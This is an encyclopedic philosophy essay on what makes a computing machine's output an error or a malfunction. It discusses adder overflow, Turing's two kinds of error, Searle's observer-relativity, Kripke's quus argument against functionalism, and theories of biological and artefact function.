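# Error, Malfunction and Knowledge in Computing Machines: In the Mechanism or in the Eye of the Observer?

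## What it takes for something to be an error

An error in a computing machine is a mismatch between what the machine did and what it ought to have done. People use the word both for a wrong sum caused by a bad memory chip and for a false sentence on a screen. Philosophers of mind and of computing disagree about what makes such descriptions true. Circuits follow the laws of physics whether the answer is right or wrong, so it is hard to see which fact about the circuits could make the difference. The same difficulty arises for malfunction, which is a system's failure to do what it is supposed to do, and for belief and knowledge, since anything that can believe can also be mistaken. Much of the argument is older than language models, which now give it practical interest. Language models are neural networks that developers train to predict text, and usually train further to answer and act as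 the developer wants.

Engineers have an official definition. The International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, in Electropedia's *error* (2024), defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one. The definition is a comparison, and it leaves open what to compare with. A shop's till may charge exactly the tax that its specification lays down while the specification has the tax rate wrong. The till's figure then agrees with the specified value and departs from the true one. Even measurement, where the world itself seems to supply the right answer, has this complication. For chemists, IUPAC's *error* (2025) defines error as the result minus the true value, and adds that since nobody can determine the true value, a conventional one stands in for it in practice. (The convention concerns the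 stand-in. It does not make the quantity itself a convention.)

A standard of correctness is whatever determines what a system ought to do or say. To call an outcome an error is to judge that it fails to meet such a standard, and philosophers disagree about where the standard comes from.

### An adder that returns 44

An adder is the part of a processor that adds binary numbers. An 8-bit adder takes two numbers of eight binary digits each and combines them column by column from the right, as a child does on paper. In each column it puts out one digit and passes a carry to the left if there is one. With eight output digits it can show the numbers from 0 to 255. Give it 200 and 100:

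```
    11001000
  + 01100100
  ----------
  1 00101100
```

The full sum, 300, needs nine binary digits. The hardware can store only eight, so it drops the ninth, leaving the binary for 44. Dropping the carry is the same as subtracting 256, a rule given in DePaul University's *Overflow and Unsigned (8 bit) integers*.

44 is the wrong sum of 200 and 100 if the machine is adding whole numbers, but the right one if it is adding modulo 256, where counting starts again at 0 after 255, much as the hours on a clock face start again after twelve. The patterns can also be read in two's complement, a convention for representing negative numbers in which a pattern that begins with a 1 stands for a number 256 lower than it otherwise would. The pattern for 200 then stands for −56.

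| What the patterns stand for | The sum | Correct answer | The output 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 200 + 100 | 300 | wrong |
| Numbers modulo 256 | 200 + 100 | 44 | right |
| Signed numbers (two's complement) | −56 + 100 | 44 | right |

The circuit and everything that happens in it are the same in every row. Processor designers rely on this. According to CCSU's teaching page *Binary Addition Algorithm*, a single MIPS instruction adds both signed and unsigned numbers, and only the test for a correct result differs. Philosophers speak of indeterminacy when the facts fit several incompatible interpretations and don't determine which is correct. The facts about this adder on this occasion look like a small case of indeterminacy.

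The processor does keep the lost carry in a separate bit that a program can inspect, but whether this bit is a sign of error depends on how one reads the other outputs. In course slides from the University of Hawaii, 240 plus 163 comes out as 147, which is "obviously wrong", and the carry bit, set to 1, reveals the error. The same slides note, however, that the result is correct for signed values. With 200 and 100, the carry bit is also 1 on every reading, including the two that make 44 correct. The textbook Dive into Systems' *Addition* gives an example in which four-bit hardware turns 12 and 7 into 3, and says this is likely to surprise someone whose goal was to add 12 and 7.

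Goals can change while the hardware stays the same. In the programming language Rust, the built-in integers originally wrapped round by definition. A proposal begun in 2014, Rust (2014), reclassified the same behaviour as a program error. In the language's reference manual, Rust's *Behavior not considered unsafe* now distinguishes arithmetic overflow, which is "erroneous", from wrapping arithmetic, which is "intentional". Rust's *Struct Wrapping* gives hashing, the scrambling of data into short codes, as an example of a use for wrapping. In a build without overflow checks, an ordinary plus sign can still silently produce 44, which counts as a mistake, although the same 44 is correct when the programmer has asked for wrapping addition.

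### Turing's two kinds of error

Alan Turing (1950) considered the complaint that machines cannot make mistakes, which he thought confused two kinds of mistake. Errors of functioning occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Errors of conclusion occur when the machine outputs something false, such as an untrue equation or English sentence. He remarked that errors of conclusion can arise only when some meaning is attached to the output signals.

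On Turing's account, it is true that abstract machines never make mistakes, because they are mathematical fictions defined by their rules and so cannot malfunction. Only the hardware that carries out (philosophers say "implements") the abstract computation can depart from it. But a machine that works perfectly can still make errors of conclusion. Turing's example is a machine that does nothing but type "0 = 1" over and over. A more ordinary example is a machine that generalises from past cases by scientific induction, a method that will sometimes lead to false results without any fault in the machine.

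A machine can also make an error of functioning without making an error of conclusion. If a loose wire made the first machine type "1 = 1", that would be an error of functioning, although the output would be true. The adder's 44 involves no error of functioning if its makers meant it to add modulo 256. It becomes an error of conclusion once somebody reads it as the answer to a question about whole numbers.

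Turing also described a machine whose false answers serve its purpose. In his imitation game, an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person, and could identify the machine by its extreme accuracy at arithmetic. Its programmers would therefore have it introduce mistakes. Each wrong sum would be an arithmetical error but would help the machine pass as a person, so it is hard to judge a machine's output without saying which standard applies.

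Turing said explicitly that errors of conclusion require a meaning. He said less about what errors of functioning require, but he defined them as cases where the machine behaves otherwise than it "was designed to do", which presupposes a design. Without one, a loose wire that changes a voltage is not an error. Both kinds of error therefore depend on something besides the present state of the hardware. Saul Kripke later argued that the hardware cannot even determine which abstract machine it is failing to match.

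### Dependence on people is not a matter of opinion

The philosopher John Searle supplied the vocabulary that most of this debate uses. In *Social Ontology* (Searle 2006), he calls features of reality "observer-independent" if they exist independently of us, as mass, photosynthesis, and the attraction between the earth and the moon do. Features that depend on us are "observer-relative", such as the fact that a piece of paper is a twenty-dollar bill. His rough test is whether the fact could have existed if there had been no conscious agents. The word "observer" is slightly misleading because it suggests someone who merely looks on. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (Searle 1995), he also counts makers, designers, owners, buyers and users as observers, and he calls observer-independent features "intrinsic".

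The test needs one correction, which Searle makes himself, because people's attitudes also require conscious agents but are not observer-relative. A banknote is money only because people treat it as money, but whether they treat it that way does not depend on what anyone thinks about it.

Something can depend on people without being a matter of opinion. Searle explains this by separating two senses of "subjective". The first concerns how a thing exists. A pain is subjective in this sense because it exists only if someone feels it, whereas a mountain exists whether or not anyone is there. The second concerns judgements, which are subjective if they can't be settled apart from people's attitudes and tastes. Either kind of subjectivity can occur without the other. Whether Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney is a matter of taste, though both mountains exist independently of us. If a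 man has a pain in his back, that is a fact, even though the pain exists only for him. Similarly, an object is a screwdriver only because people made it or use it as one, but anyone who takes it for a spoon is mistaken.

If errors in machines are observer-relative, that does not make them arbitrary. Under the C language standard, unsigned arithmetic never overflows, because it is defined as modulo arithmetic, in which a result that is too large wraps round to a smaller number. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University nonetheless tells C programmers to prevent wrapping, especially in numbers that determine how much memory to reserve. If such a number wraps to a small value, the program can write past the end of the memory it reserved, and an attacker may be able to use that to run their own code. The SEI makes an exception for wrapping that a program needs to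 work properly, and recommends that programmers mark it with a comment. It also warns that no tool can repair these faults automatically, because a repair would break code in which the programmer intended the number to wrap. Whether wrapping is a fault therefore depends on what the programmer intended, which other people can check by reading the comment.

Miller, in *Artefacts and Collective Intentionality*, doubts that the label "observer-relative" is useful for made things, and calls Searle's claim about artefacts "either false or trivial". A screwdriver's designers gave it its shape and size on purpose, and they intended the process by which it draws out a screw. This matters for errors because what a designer intended is a fact about the past, which later observers can discover or get wrong but cannot change by looking at the tool differently.

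### Aboutness, belief and knowledge

A machine can make what Turing called an error of conclusion only if its outputs mean something. Philosophers call this property intentionality, which is the property of being about something, as beliefs, sentences and maps are. The term has no special connection with intending to do things. A state misrepresents something when it is about that thing but presents it as it is not. For example, a street map that shows a bridge nobody built is still a map of the town, but it misrepresents the town.

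The map is about the town because cartographers and readers take it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, aboutness that a thing has only because minds give it meaning. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* (Kroes, 2003) explains that, on Searle's view, even the sentence "Snow is white" represents something because people assign it that function, just as they assign a landmark its function. Searle credits minds with original intentionality, which is aboutness that does not derive from anything else. The adder's 00101100 appears to have only derived intentionality, and people could have taken it as the answer to −56 + 100 as easily as to 200 + 100.

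To believe something is to take it to be true. People can believe something even when they aren't thinking about it. Searle gives the example of his belief in 1995 that Bill Clinton was president, which he held even when he was thinking about other things. Beliefs have a standard of correctness, because a belief is mistaken if what is believed is false. If a machine had beliefs of its own, it could therefore be mistaken regardless of what its users wanted from it.

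Knowledge requires more than a true belief. Someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time has a true belief about the time but does not know what time it is. Philosophers dispute what else is required (good reasons, perhaps, or a reliable way of finding out), but most agree that a belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge. So for a machine to know something, it must have states that amount to beliefs, and their truth must not be an accident.

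### Where the error might be

One answer is that the error is in the mechanism. Repair practice supports this, since technicians find faults by opening the machine, and a cracked joint is there no matter who looks. The best-known version in the philosophy of computing is Gualtiero Piccinini's. *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (Dewhurst, 2020) reports that, for Piccinini, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to compute, so its parts can malfunction and the machine can miscompute, or compute wrongly. This account depends on the notion of function. A crack is a physical fact, but it is a fault only relative to what the part is for, and the adder suggests that inspecting the part more closely will not reveal what it is for.

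Searle holds that all functions are observer-relative, so he would look to people for the standard of error. This accounts for both the adder and Rust, because whether a result is an error then depends on people's purposes. Dewhurst partly shares this view. He attributes mistakes of design and programming to the designer or programmer rather than the machine, but still allows that hardware can malfunction. The view is harder to apply to the observers themselves. A woman who adds 200 and 100 in her head and gets 44 seems to have made a mistake whether or not anyone else assesses her. If her mistake depended on a second person's assessment, that assessment would depend on a third person's, and so on. Searle can stop this regress because he counts mental states as observer-independent, but he must then explain what brains have that circuits lack.

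An error might also lie in a relation between a mechanism, its history and its use. A red patch of skin, for example, is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, which depends on something outside the patch but not on an observer. Chris Tucker's account of miscomputation, which Dewhurst also describes, treats error as this kind of relation. The machine's present structure determines what it does, its designers' intentions or its history of selection determine what it is supposed to do, and an error is a mismatch between the two. Suppose two engineers build physically identical adders, one to count people through a turnstile and the other for hashing. On this account, the same output of 44 could be an error only in the turnstile.

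The historical account seems to fit how people talk about broken machines better than either rival does, but it needs a rule for which part of the history counts. A buyer may put the hashing chip in a turnstile, and the same output will then be correct by the designer's purpose and an error by the user's, or the reverse. The account also doesn't settle by itself whether error depends on observers. Standards set by designers and users depend on minds, but if natural selection, which has no mind, can also set a standard, then some things could go wrong even if nobody had ever wanted anything from them.

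## Why malfunction is not a physical property: Kripke's argument

The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that someone who knew every physical fact about a calculator still could not work out from those facts whether it was malfunctioning. A calculator malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and the physical facts cover only what it has done and would do. If he is right, error does not lie in the mechanism alone.

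Kripke's target was functionalism, the theory that a mental state is a belief or a pain because of what causes it and what it causes, whatever it is made of. In the version Hilary Putnam proposed in the 1960s, mental states resemble the steps of a program. A mechanical adder carries a one by turning a gear, and an electronic adder does it by sending a pulse. A mind might likewise run on different kinds of hardware. The most popular objection was that a list of causes and effects omits how pain feels. Kripke instead attacked the part of the theory that looked strongest, the assumption that a physical machine runs one particular program.

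Kripke published only a sketch of the argument, in a footnote of about a page and a half (pp. 35–37) in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In 1984 he developed it in lectures at Duke University and at a Wittgenstein conference in Kirchberg am Wechsel, Austria. Jeff Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, and John Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, have reported the unpublished material. Burgess worked from a transcript of the Austrian lecture and hoped that it would soon be published. It seems not to have been, since the Saul Kripke Center's *Newsletter #2* (2026) still lists the lecture among archive material the Center is digitising and curating. Some of the argument may therefore owe its form to Buechner and Burgess. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*,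 acknowledges that his earlier account does not separate his own points from Kripke's except where he quotes Kripke.

### Plus and quus

The best-known example in the 1982 book concerns a person. Suppose that a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and 57 merely keeps the example small.) Someone now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that this is a mistake, because the sign "+", as she has always used it, stood for a different function, which Kripke calls "quus":

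```
x quus y  =  x + y,  if x and y are both less than 57
          =  5,      otherwise
```

Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus. Both functions give 4 for 2 and 2, and 110 for 55 and 55. They differ only when at least one of the numbers is 57 or more, and she has never done a sum like that. If she meant quus all along and wants to keep using the sign in the same way, she should now answer 5.

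The sceptic accepts the arithmetic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that Kripke distinguishes two senses in which 125 can be correct. It is correct in the arithmetical sense because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, regardless of what anyone means. It is correct in what he calls the metalinguistic sense only if "+", as the woman uses it, stands for addition. The sceptic allows that she recalls everything she has said and thought, but asks which fact about her makes "+" stand for addition. Kripke agreed that the sceptic's suggestion was wild and no doubt false, but said that if it is false, there must be some fact that makes it so.

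A calculator on which nobody has entered a number above 56 has the same record as the woman. It is a simpler case in one way, because nobody can ask it what it meant. Entering 68 + 57 does not settle which function it computes. An answer of 125 rules out quus only if the calculator was working properly when it displayed that answer. Even then, other functions agree with addition on every sum tried so far and differ from it on sums not yet tried.

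### Three attempts to say what makes a machine a multiplier

Burgess sets out Kripke's argument as three difficulties for anyone who wants to say what makes a machine multiply. (He uses multiplication where Kripke's book uses addition.) The second and third difficulties each arise from an attempt to avoid the one before.

If a machine multiplies only when it can give the product of any two numbers, then no physical machine multiplies, because its storage is limited. Kripke spent much of his lecture on finite automata, idealised machines with a fixed number of internal states, and explained why they can add but cannot multiply. To add two numbers column by column, an automaton has to store only whether to carry a one, however long the numbers are. But suppose it has to multiply a 1 followed by a thousand zeros by itself, which gives a 1 followed by two thousand zeros. Working from the right,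 the automaton reaches the end of both inputs about halfway through the answer, and must then output nearly a thousand more zeros before the final 1. If it has fewer internal states than that, it must return to a state it has already been in, and from then on it repeats itself and never reaches the 1. An automaton with more states fails in the same way on longer numbers.

Real adders also have a limit, which the 8-bit adder exceeded when it returned 44 for 200 + 100. In a comment on the philosopher Edward Feser's blog post about Kripke's argument, a computer scientist concluded "All quadd" from the fact that every practical machine runs out of digits somewhere.

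A functionalist may reply that the right comparison is with a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer with unlimited storage, which can multiply numbers of any size. But a Turing machine is an abstract object, and Kripke thought "Turing program" would be a less misleading name for it. The things that run such programs are made of metal, silicon or flesh. They slip occasionally and eventually break down for good, so a machine's lifetime output is a finite list of answers, some of them wrong. To show how little such a list determines, Burgess defines "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers if both are less than N and zero otherwise. N is larger than any number a machine will ever receive, so multiplication and nultiplication agree on every problem a machine will meet.

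Breakdowns further widen the range of functions the machine could be said to compute. When a gear sticks, people disregard the answers that follow. This is justified if the machine is a multiplier, but Buechner points out that the supposed breakdown might be part of the normal operation of a machine that computes something else. Similarly, Feser says that a machine with a melted component could be working correctly relative to an eccentric enough program, and that it would be faulty relative to that program if the component had failed to melt.

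Kripke objects that it is circular to idealise by defining a multiplier as a machine that would give the product if it did not malfunction. The calculator that displayed 125 for 68 + 57 worked properly if it is an adder, and under ideal conditions it would display 125 again. If it is a quus machine, it malfunctioned, and under ideal conditions it would have displayed 5. Nobody can say what the calculator would do without malfunctions until they know which function it computes, which is what the idealisation was supposed to establish.

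### A predicate with two places

Grammatically, "is malfunctioning" looks like "is hot", a one-place predicate that attributes a property to a single object. Kripke held that the one-place predicate "x is malfunctioning" does not express a physical property. A thing malfunctions if it is not doing what it is supposed to do, and physicists gave up the idea that things are supposed to do anything in the seventeenth century, when they stopped saying that heavy objects fall because they are trying to reach where they belong. In Burgess's formulation, the predicate people have to use instead is "x is malfunctioning if considered as an implementation of Turing program y". This predicate has two places, one for the object and one for the program, but the everyday phrase leaves the program unstated.

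| The display for 68 + 57 | Considered as an implementation of plus | Considered as an implementation of quus |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | no sign of malfunction | malfunctioning |
| 5 | malfunctioning | no sign of malfunction |

Once somebody has specified the program, whether a machine is malfunctioning may well be a matter of physics. Burgess allows that "x is malfunctioning if considered as an implementation of" a particular program arguably expresses a physical property, and a technician with a voltmeter could find out whether a given chip has it. But physics does not determine which program to consider the chip an implementation of. Burgess adds that, strictly, the predicate needs a third place, besides the object and the program, for how one matches the object's physical states to the program's states. The 8-bit adder needed this too, since its patterns could stand for signed or unsigned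 numbers.

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A thing malfunctions only if it fails to do what it is supposed to do.
2. What a computing machine is supposed to do is carry out some program.
3. The physical facts about a machine fit many programs, and the same behaviour is a malfunction relative to some of them and normal operation relative to others.
4. Nothing in the physical facts about the machine selects one of these programs as the one it is supposed to carry out.
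5. Therefore the physical facts about the machine do not determine whether it is malfunctioning.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi reached a similar conclusion before Kripke. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he argued that physics and chemistry alone are not enough to distinguish a working machine of any kind from a broken one. We have to know how the machine serves its purpose before we can use physics to explain why it has stopped doing so. Kripke adds that the problem remains even if everybody agrees that an object is a computer, because they still have to say what it computes.

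### Calculators from the shop and from the sky

People rarely notice that the program is missing from the description, because nearly every computer they meet was built by someone who had a program in mind. The designers of a calculator intended it to add, and that intention fills the second place in the predicate. The designers' intentions also deal with the other difficulties. If they decided that the calculator should show an "E" when a result has more than eight digits, then the "E" is correct, and we need not suppose that the calculator computes an infinite function. If they meant it to run on a charged battery, what it does on a flat one isn't evidence of some other program. Their intentions may not settle cases they never considered.

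Kripke contrasts such a calculator with an object that just fell from the sky. The object might have dropped from a passing spacecraft, in which case it had designers and there is a fact about what they intended, even if nobody on earth can discover it. Or it might have had no maker, if chance had brought its atoms together in the form of a calculator. Such an object would still display 125 for 68 + 57, and anyone who found it could supply a program by using it for sums. But if it stopped working before anybody found it, nothing about the object would make this the breakdown of an adder rather than the normal end of a process that happened to resemble adding for a while.

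On Kripke's view, a functionalist has to treat the brain as an object without a designer. No human designed the first brain, and functionalists generally would not want to call it a god's invention. Burgess thinks that when functionalists explain minds by comparing them with computers, they rely on an ambiguity in the word "function", which can mean what a thing does or what it is for. A computer has a function in both senses because somebody designed it. Burgess also says that a divine designer would not help unless he had revealed his intentions. That seems right about what people could know, but a secret intention would still make one program the correct one, as the unknown makers' intentions do for the calculator from the spacecraft.

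### Inspecting the circuit

Many people with a background in computing think the argument overlooks something obvious. Several of Feser's readers objected that inputs and outputs may be ambiguous but circuits are not. One, who had worked as a programmer for ten years, said that if people found a calculator on an alien planet, they could certainly work out whether it was an adding machine or a quadding machine.

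Much of this is right. A machine that computes quus needs extra parts to compare each number with 57 and output 5 if either is 57 or more. An engineer who opened the calculator and found no such parts would know that it would display 125 for 68 + 57, even if nobody had ever tried that sum. So Kripke's argument can't rest on the calculator's limited record of past sums, because the engineer can tell what the machine will do with sums outside that record, and by what steps.

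The sceptic can accept all of this, because his claim was that the calculator *ought* to display 5. Suppose a factory makes quus machines and a worker forgets to fit the parts that check for 57. The faulty quus machine is then physically identical to a good adder. Opening it up reveals that it lacks those parts, but whether it should have them depends on what the factory was trying to make. The engineer on the alien planet would probably guess right, because she can reason about what makers are likely to want. But her evidence would then be about the makers, so she could not make the same inference about the object with no maker.

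Other readers gave examples that support Kripke. A pocket calculator that displays "Error" when a result is too large might be adding and failing, or it might be computing a different operation that agrees with addition up to a limit and gives "Error" beyond it. Even a blown circuit can be intended, since a fuse is designed to blow. Another reader described a device that takes 0101 and 1010 and returns 1111, and asked what it was doing. It could be adding 5 and 10 to make 15, or applying the logical operation OR, which outputs a 1 wherever either input has a 1. Trying other inputs would distinguish these two. But he had also stipulated that 0 stands for high voltage and 1 for low. If the device performs OR on that convention, then it performs AND on the opposite one, for every possible input, and nobody can tell which convention is correct by inspecting the hardware.

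One reader compared computers with animals. He said it is plainly false that nothing in a cow's physical features shows whether it is sick, and asked why we should believe the same thing about computers. The comparison is fair, but a vet who examines a cow already knows what its organs are supposed to do. Whether natural selection could make an organ's function a fact about cows is a further question.

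Buechner (2018) denies that Kripke's argument is merely a form of what he calls weak scepticism, which challenges a claim to knowledge but allows that some evidence could support it. Looking inside the machine would provide the kind of evidence that answers a weak sceptic. It shows what the calculator will do next, which is usually what an engineer wants to know.

### Dispositions under ideal conditions

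A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as a glass's tendency to break when dropped. On a dispositional theory, a person means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer with the sum under suitable conditions. On the corresponding theory of calculators, a calculator adds if it is disposed to display the sum under suitable conditions. Both theories work only if we can say which conditions are suitable.

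One problem is that dispositions cover only finitely many cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Simon Blackburn's objection that even a glass has dispositions that cover endlessly many. It is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps a person is disposed in the same sense to add numbers too long for her to take in. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same glass, whereas a person who could add such numbers would need something like a brain the size of the universe. With a brain like that she could also beat the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to become world champion now. The reply seems at least as strong for calculators, since one with a circuit a million times as wide would be a different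 calculator.

A second problem is that a simple dispositional theory cannot account for systematic mistakes. The encyclopedia's example is Smith, who forgets to carry and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If what he means by "+" depends on what he is disposed to say, then he means a function for which 28 is correct, and he has made no mistake. Likewise, a calculator with a broken carry wire reliably displays 28, so on this theory it is a machine for adding without carrying, and it works correctly.

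Jared Warren tries to deal with this by describing normal conditions without mentioning meaning. People are in a normal situation when nothing is interfering with their general mental functioning, such as drunkenness, exhaustion or mind-bending chemicals in the air. On his account, someone means addition if, in the great majority of normal situations, she is stably disposed to answer with the sum. The encyclopedia objects that a person who fits this description might mean addition and be answering correctly, or might mean some function like quus and be consistently getting it wrong. Describing her as sober and rested does not rule out all the functions she might be getting wrong, unless the description includes the condition that she means addition.

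For a calculator, normal conditions might be a dry room, a moderate temperature and the right voltage. The appeal to normal conditions accounts for temporary faults. If a surge of current makes a calculator display 126 once, the dispositional theorist can point to the objective fact that this answer differs from what the calculator displays under normal conditions. The theory does less well with permanent faults, since the calculator with the broken wire displays 28 even in a dry room at the right voltage. Calling the broken wire an abnormal condition already assumes that the calculator is supposed to carry.

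Small machines also show that the problem has little to do with untested cases. A technician could test the 8-bit adder on all 65,536 pairs of numbers it accepts and still ask whether the 44 in her complete table of answers was correct. *A Dilemma for Dispositional Answers to Kripkenstein's Challenge* (Guardo, 2023) makes a similar point about people. ("Kripkenstein" is a nickname for Wittgenstein as Kripke interprets him.) The sceptic can question the answer 125 even if the woman has given it many times before, because the issue is whether it agrees with what she intended by "+", and her earlier answers are not her intention. Guardo concludes that dispositional theories would still have a problem even if they could deal with large numbers and with mistakes.

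### Stabler and the standard account of computing

Edward Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defended the standard account of computing soon after Kripke's lectures. He took Kripke to be objecting that we cannot claim, without circularity, that a physical system realises a particular function with infinitely many possible inputs. He thought "a very minor and natural elaboration" of the standard account was enough to avoid this problem.

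On the standard account, roughly, a system computes a function if its physical states can be read as inputs and outputs so that its workings take it from each input to the right output. To avoid circularity, one has to describe the conditions under which this would happen without mentioning the function. This seems possible, since physicists can say how a pendulum would swing if there were no friction, without assuming anything about what pendulums are for. Similarly, one could say what a circuit would do if no part changed its resistance and somebody kept adding storage, and it might be a physical truth that it would then produce sums. If so, Kripke's charge of circularity is too strong, because one can idealise a machine's behaviour before deciding what it computes.

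But the pendulum also shows how far this falls short of an account of error. Friction slows a real pendulum, and nobody says that the pendulum is swinging incorrectly. It merely differs from an idealised pendulum. Likewise, a circuit might produce sums under one set of physical conditions and the values of some other function under another set. Both would be facts about it, and neither would make its actual outputs wrong. A defence like Stabler's may therefore succeed in showing that machines compute functions while leaving it open whether they malfunction. (Putnam and Searle went on to doubt the first part as well, on the ground that there are too many ways of reading physical states.)

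### The simplest program

Most people ignore quus because plus is simpler. Perhaps a machine implements the simplest program that comes reasonably close to what it does. Kripke replied that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity. He also thought that any human measure would itself need interpreting, so the sceptic could raise the same doubt about the word "simple".

David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that the things that have them really are alike, independently of human beings. Having unit electric charge is a perfectly natural property. Adding is a good deal less natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", because its definition has to say that the numbers are both less than 57, or else the answer is 5. Lewis concluded that adding is a more eligible thing to intend. Burgess compares the idea to cutting a diamond. The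 cutter taps only a small part of the surface, but the stone splits along a plane that was already there. Similarly, on this view, people's limited practice with sums picks out a whole function because the world already contains the division between adding and quadding. Burgess says he can only respond with an incredulous stare, and he asks whether Kripke could do better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports more specific objections. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that would apply both to the properties in laws of nature and to mathematical functions. Another objection is that people know what they mean without first working out which function is most natural. That may count against Lewis's view of speakers, but not against the same view of calculators, because a calculator can add without knowing that it does.

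Machines raise a different difficulty. When a calculator's display has stuck at 0, the simplest function that fits its behaviour is the one that always gives 0, and the calculator computes this perfectly. We can count it as broken only if we prefer a function that fits its behaviour badly, and simplicity gives us no reason to. The 8-bit adder raises a milder form of the same difficulty. It gives the ordinary sum for just over half of its 65,536 pairs, and the sum modulo 256 for all of them. Ordinary addition is arguably the simpler function, but addition modulo 256 fits better, and it isn't clear how much fit one should give up for how much simplicity. So Lewis's view, if it is right, rules out quus, which engineers never had to worry about, but doesn't settle whether 44 is a fault, which they need to know.

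### Machines but not people

One can also accept the conclusion for machines but reject it for people. A calculator would then malfunction only relative to the program somebody intended for it, while it would simply be a fact about its designers that they intended addition. This is close to Searle's view of artefacts, and it explains why a shop-bought calculator can be broken but the one that chance assembled cannot. It also preserves Kripke's case against functionalism. If a person were only a computer that nobody designed, there would be no fact about whether she was adding, and on this view there is one.

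The sceptic's argument in Kripke's 1982 book was about people, however, so it applies to the designer too. If nothing makes it true that she means plus, she cannot give the calculator a standard by intending it to compute plus. One answer is that meaning addition is a basic kind of state, which nobody can explain in terms of dispositions, images or feelings. Kripke thought this a desperate move that left the nature of the state "completely mysterious". Colin McGinn objected that the sceptic assumes without argument that facts about meaning must reduce to facts of some other kind, and Boghossian is sympathetic to treating the contents of thoughts as irreducible. If they are right, people have something that calculators lack, but what it is and how a brain comes to have it still need explaining.

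Kripke's Wittgenstein instead accepts that there is no fact of the sort the sceptic demands, but holds that members of a community may say that someone means addition by "+" if her answers agree with theirs often enough. This makes it harder to treat people and machines differently, since a calculator's answers can agree with the community's too. Kripke might not have combined this answer with his argument about machines, since Burgess reports that in the Austrian lecture, unlike in the book, Kripke emphasised that he was speaking for himself.

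It is also unclear how much of functionalism the argument refutes. Kripke expected it to apply to every version, but Burgess says he cannot see how it applies to Lewis's, which identifies mental states by their typical causes and effects and doesn't mention programs.

A functionalist might say that something other than a human designer determines which program the brain is supposed to run. Feser argues that God would be a poor choice even for believers, because the meaning of a sentence lies with the people who use it, and if God were the brain's programmer, the meaning of human thoughts would lie with him rather than with the people who have them. Most functionalists would rather appeal to natural selection. In Feser's account of his chapter, Buechner replies that any program natural selection might have put into the brain has an alternative with equal survival value. An animal that never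 had to deal with 57 of anything would do just as well with quus as with plus.

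## Where functions come from: designers, users and natural selection

A calculator with a stuck display is broken because it is supposed to show sums, and Kripke held that its designers determine what it is supposed to do. A heart has no human designer, yet a cardiologist will say it has failed when it stops pumping. If that is true whether or not anybody wants the heart to pump, then things can go wrong without an observer, and the same might hold for some machines. Whether it is true depends on what a function is.

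### Hearts and safety valves

Searle applies his claim that functions are observer-relative even to the heart. He accepts that hearts pump blood and that pumping helps keep animals alive, whatever anyone thinks. But when we call pumping the heart's *function*, he says, we add that survival is good. If people cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one. If they cared above all about death, cancer would have the function of hastening it. He thinks physiologists do discover functions, but only because they take the value of life for granted.

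Searle's main reason is that causes alone can't determine what something is supposed to do. A safety valve's function is to prevent explosions, even if the valve is so badly made that it doesn't prevent any. A thing's function therefore can't be the same as what it does. Searle concludes that we must define functions either purely by causes or by something people value, such as health or survival. If we use only causes, pumping is just one of the heart's effects, alongside thumping, and nothing makes it the heart's function.

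Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, replies that Searle has run together two questions, whether a statement about functions is true and whether it is worth knowing. He treats a function as a relation between four things:

```
The function of part X, with respect to goal state G,
in system S, is to do A.

True if and only if S's having G depends on X's doing A.
```

Weber thinks that a statement about functions is neither true nor false until somebody specifies a goal state, much as Kripke thought that a machine can be said to malfunction only relative to a program. The goal state can be survival, or just the circulation of blood, and it need not be anybody's goal. Once it is specified, the truth of the statement does not depend on anyone's values. Survival depends on the heart's pumping even if nobody cares about survival.

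Weber seems right about this, but a theory of error needs more. Relative to making noise, the heart's function is to thump, and that is just as objective. The relation also doesn't explain why a stopped heart is defective, rather than just one more thing that survival no longer depends on. Weber doesn't try to explain this. He sees nothing normative in biological functions beyond the fact that a part may fail to do what it is disposed to do. So he may have refuted Searle's claim that functions depend on our values without answering Searle's point about safety valves.

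### Screwdrivers and coins

Searle's theory also has trouble with tools, where one would expect it to do best. He says in a footnote that a coin is not a screwdriver, although people can turn screws with it. Elsewhere he says that we have no metaphysical doubts about whether something is a screwdriver, because its physical features enable it to work as one. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, points out that a coin's physical features also enable it to turn screws. The coin fits only some screws, but the same is true of a carpenter's screwdriver, which is useless for repairing a tiny mechanism.

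Searle needs to distinguish a thing's proper function, which is what it is for, from an accidental function that someone happens to find for it. Physics alone can't separate the two, because a coin and a screwdriver both turn screws. One could appeal to the coin's designers, who meant it to be money, but Kroes asks why designers should have this authority rather than users or manufacturers, and he finds no answer in Searle.

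Kroes also shows why malfunction matters to an account of function. If every screwdriver worked, "its function is to drive screws" would mean only that it has a shape that drives screws under suitable conditions, and we would not need to refer to purposes. But screwdrivers wear out. A good one becomes a bad one and eventually only a piece of metal. To say which stage it has reached, somebody has to judge how well a screwdriver ought to work.

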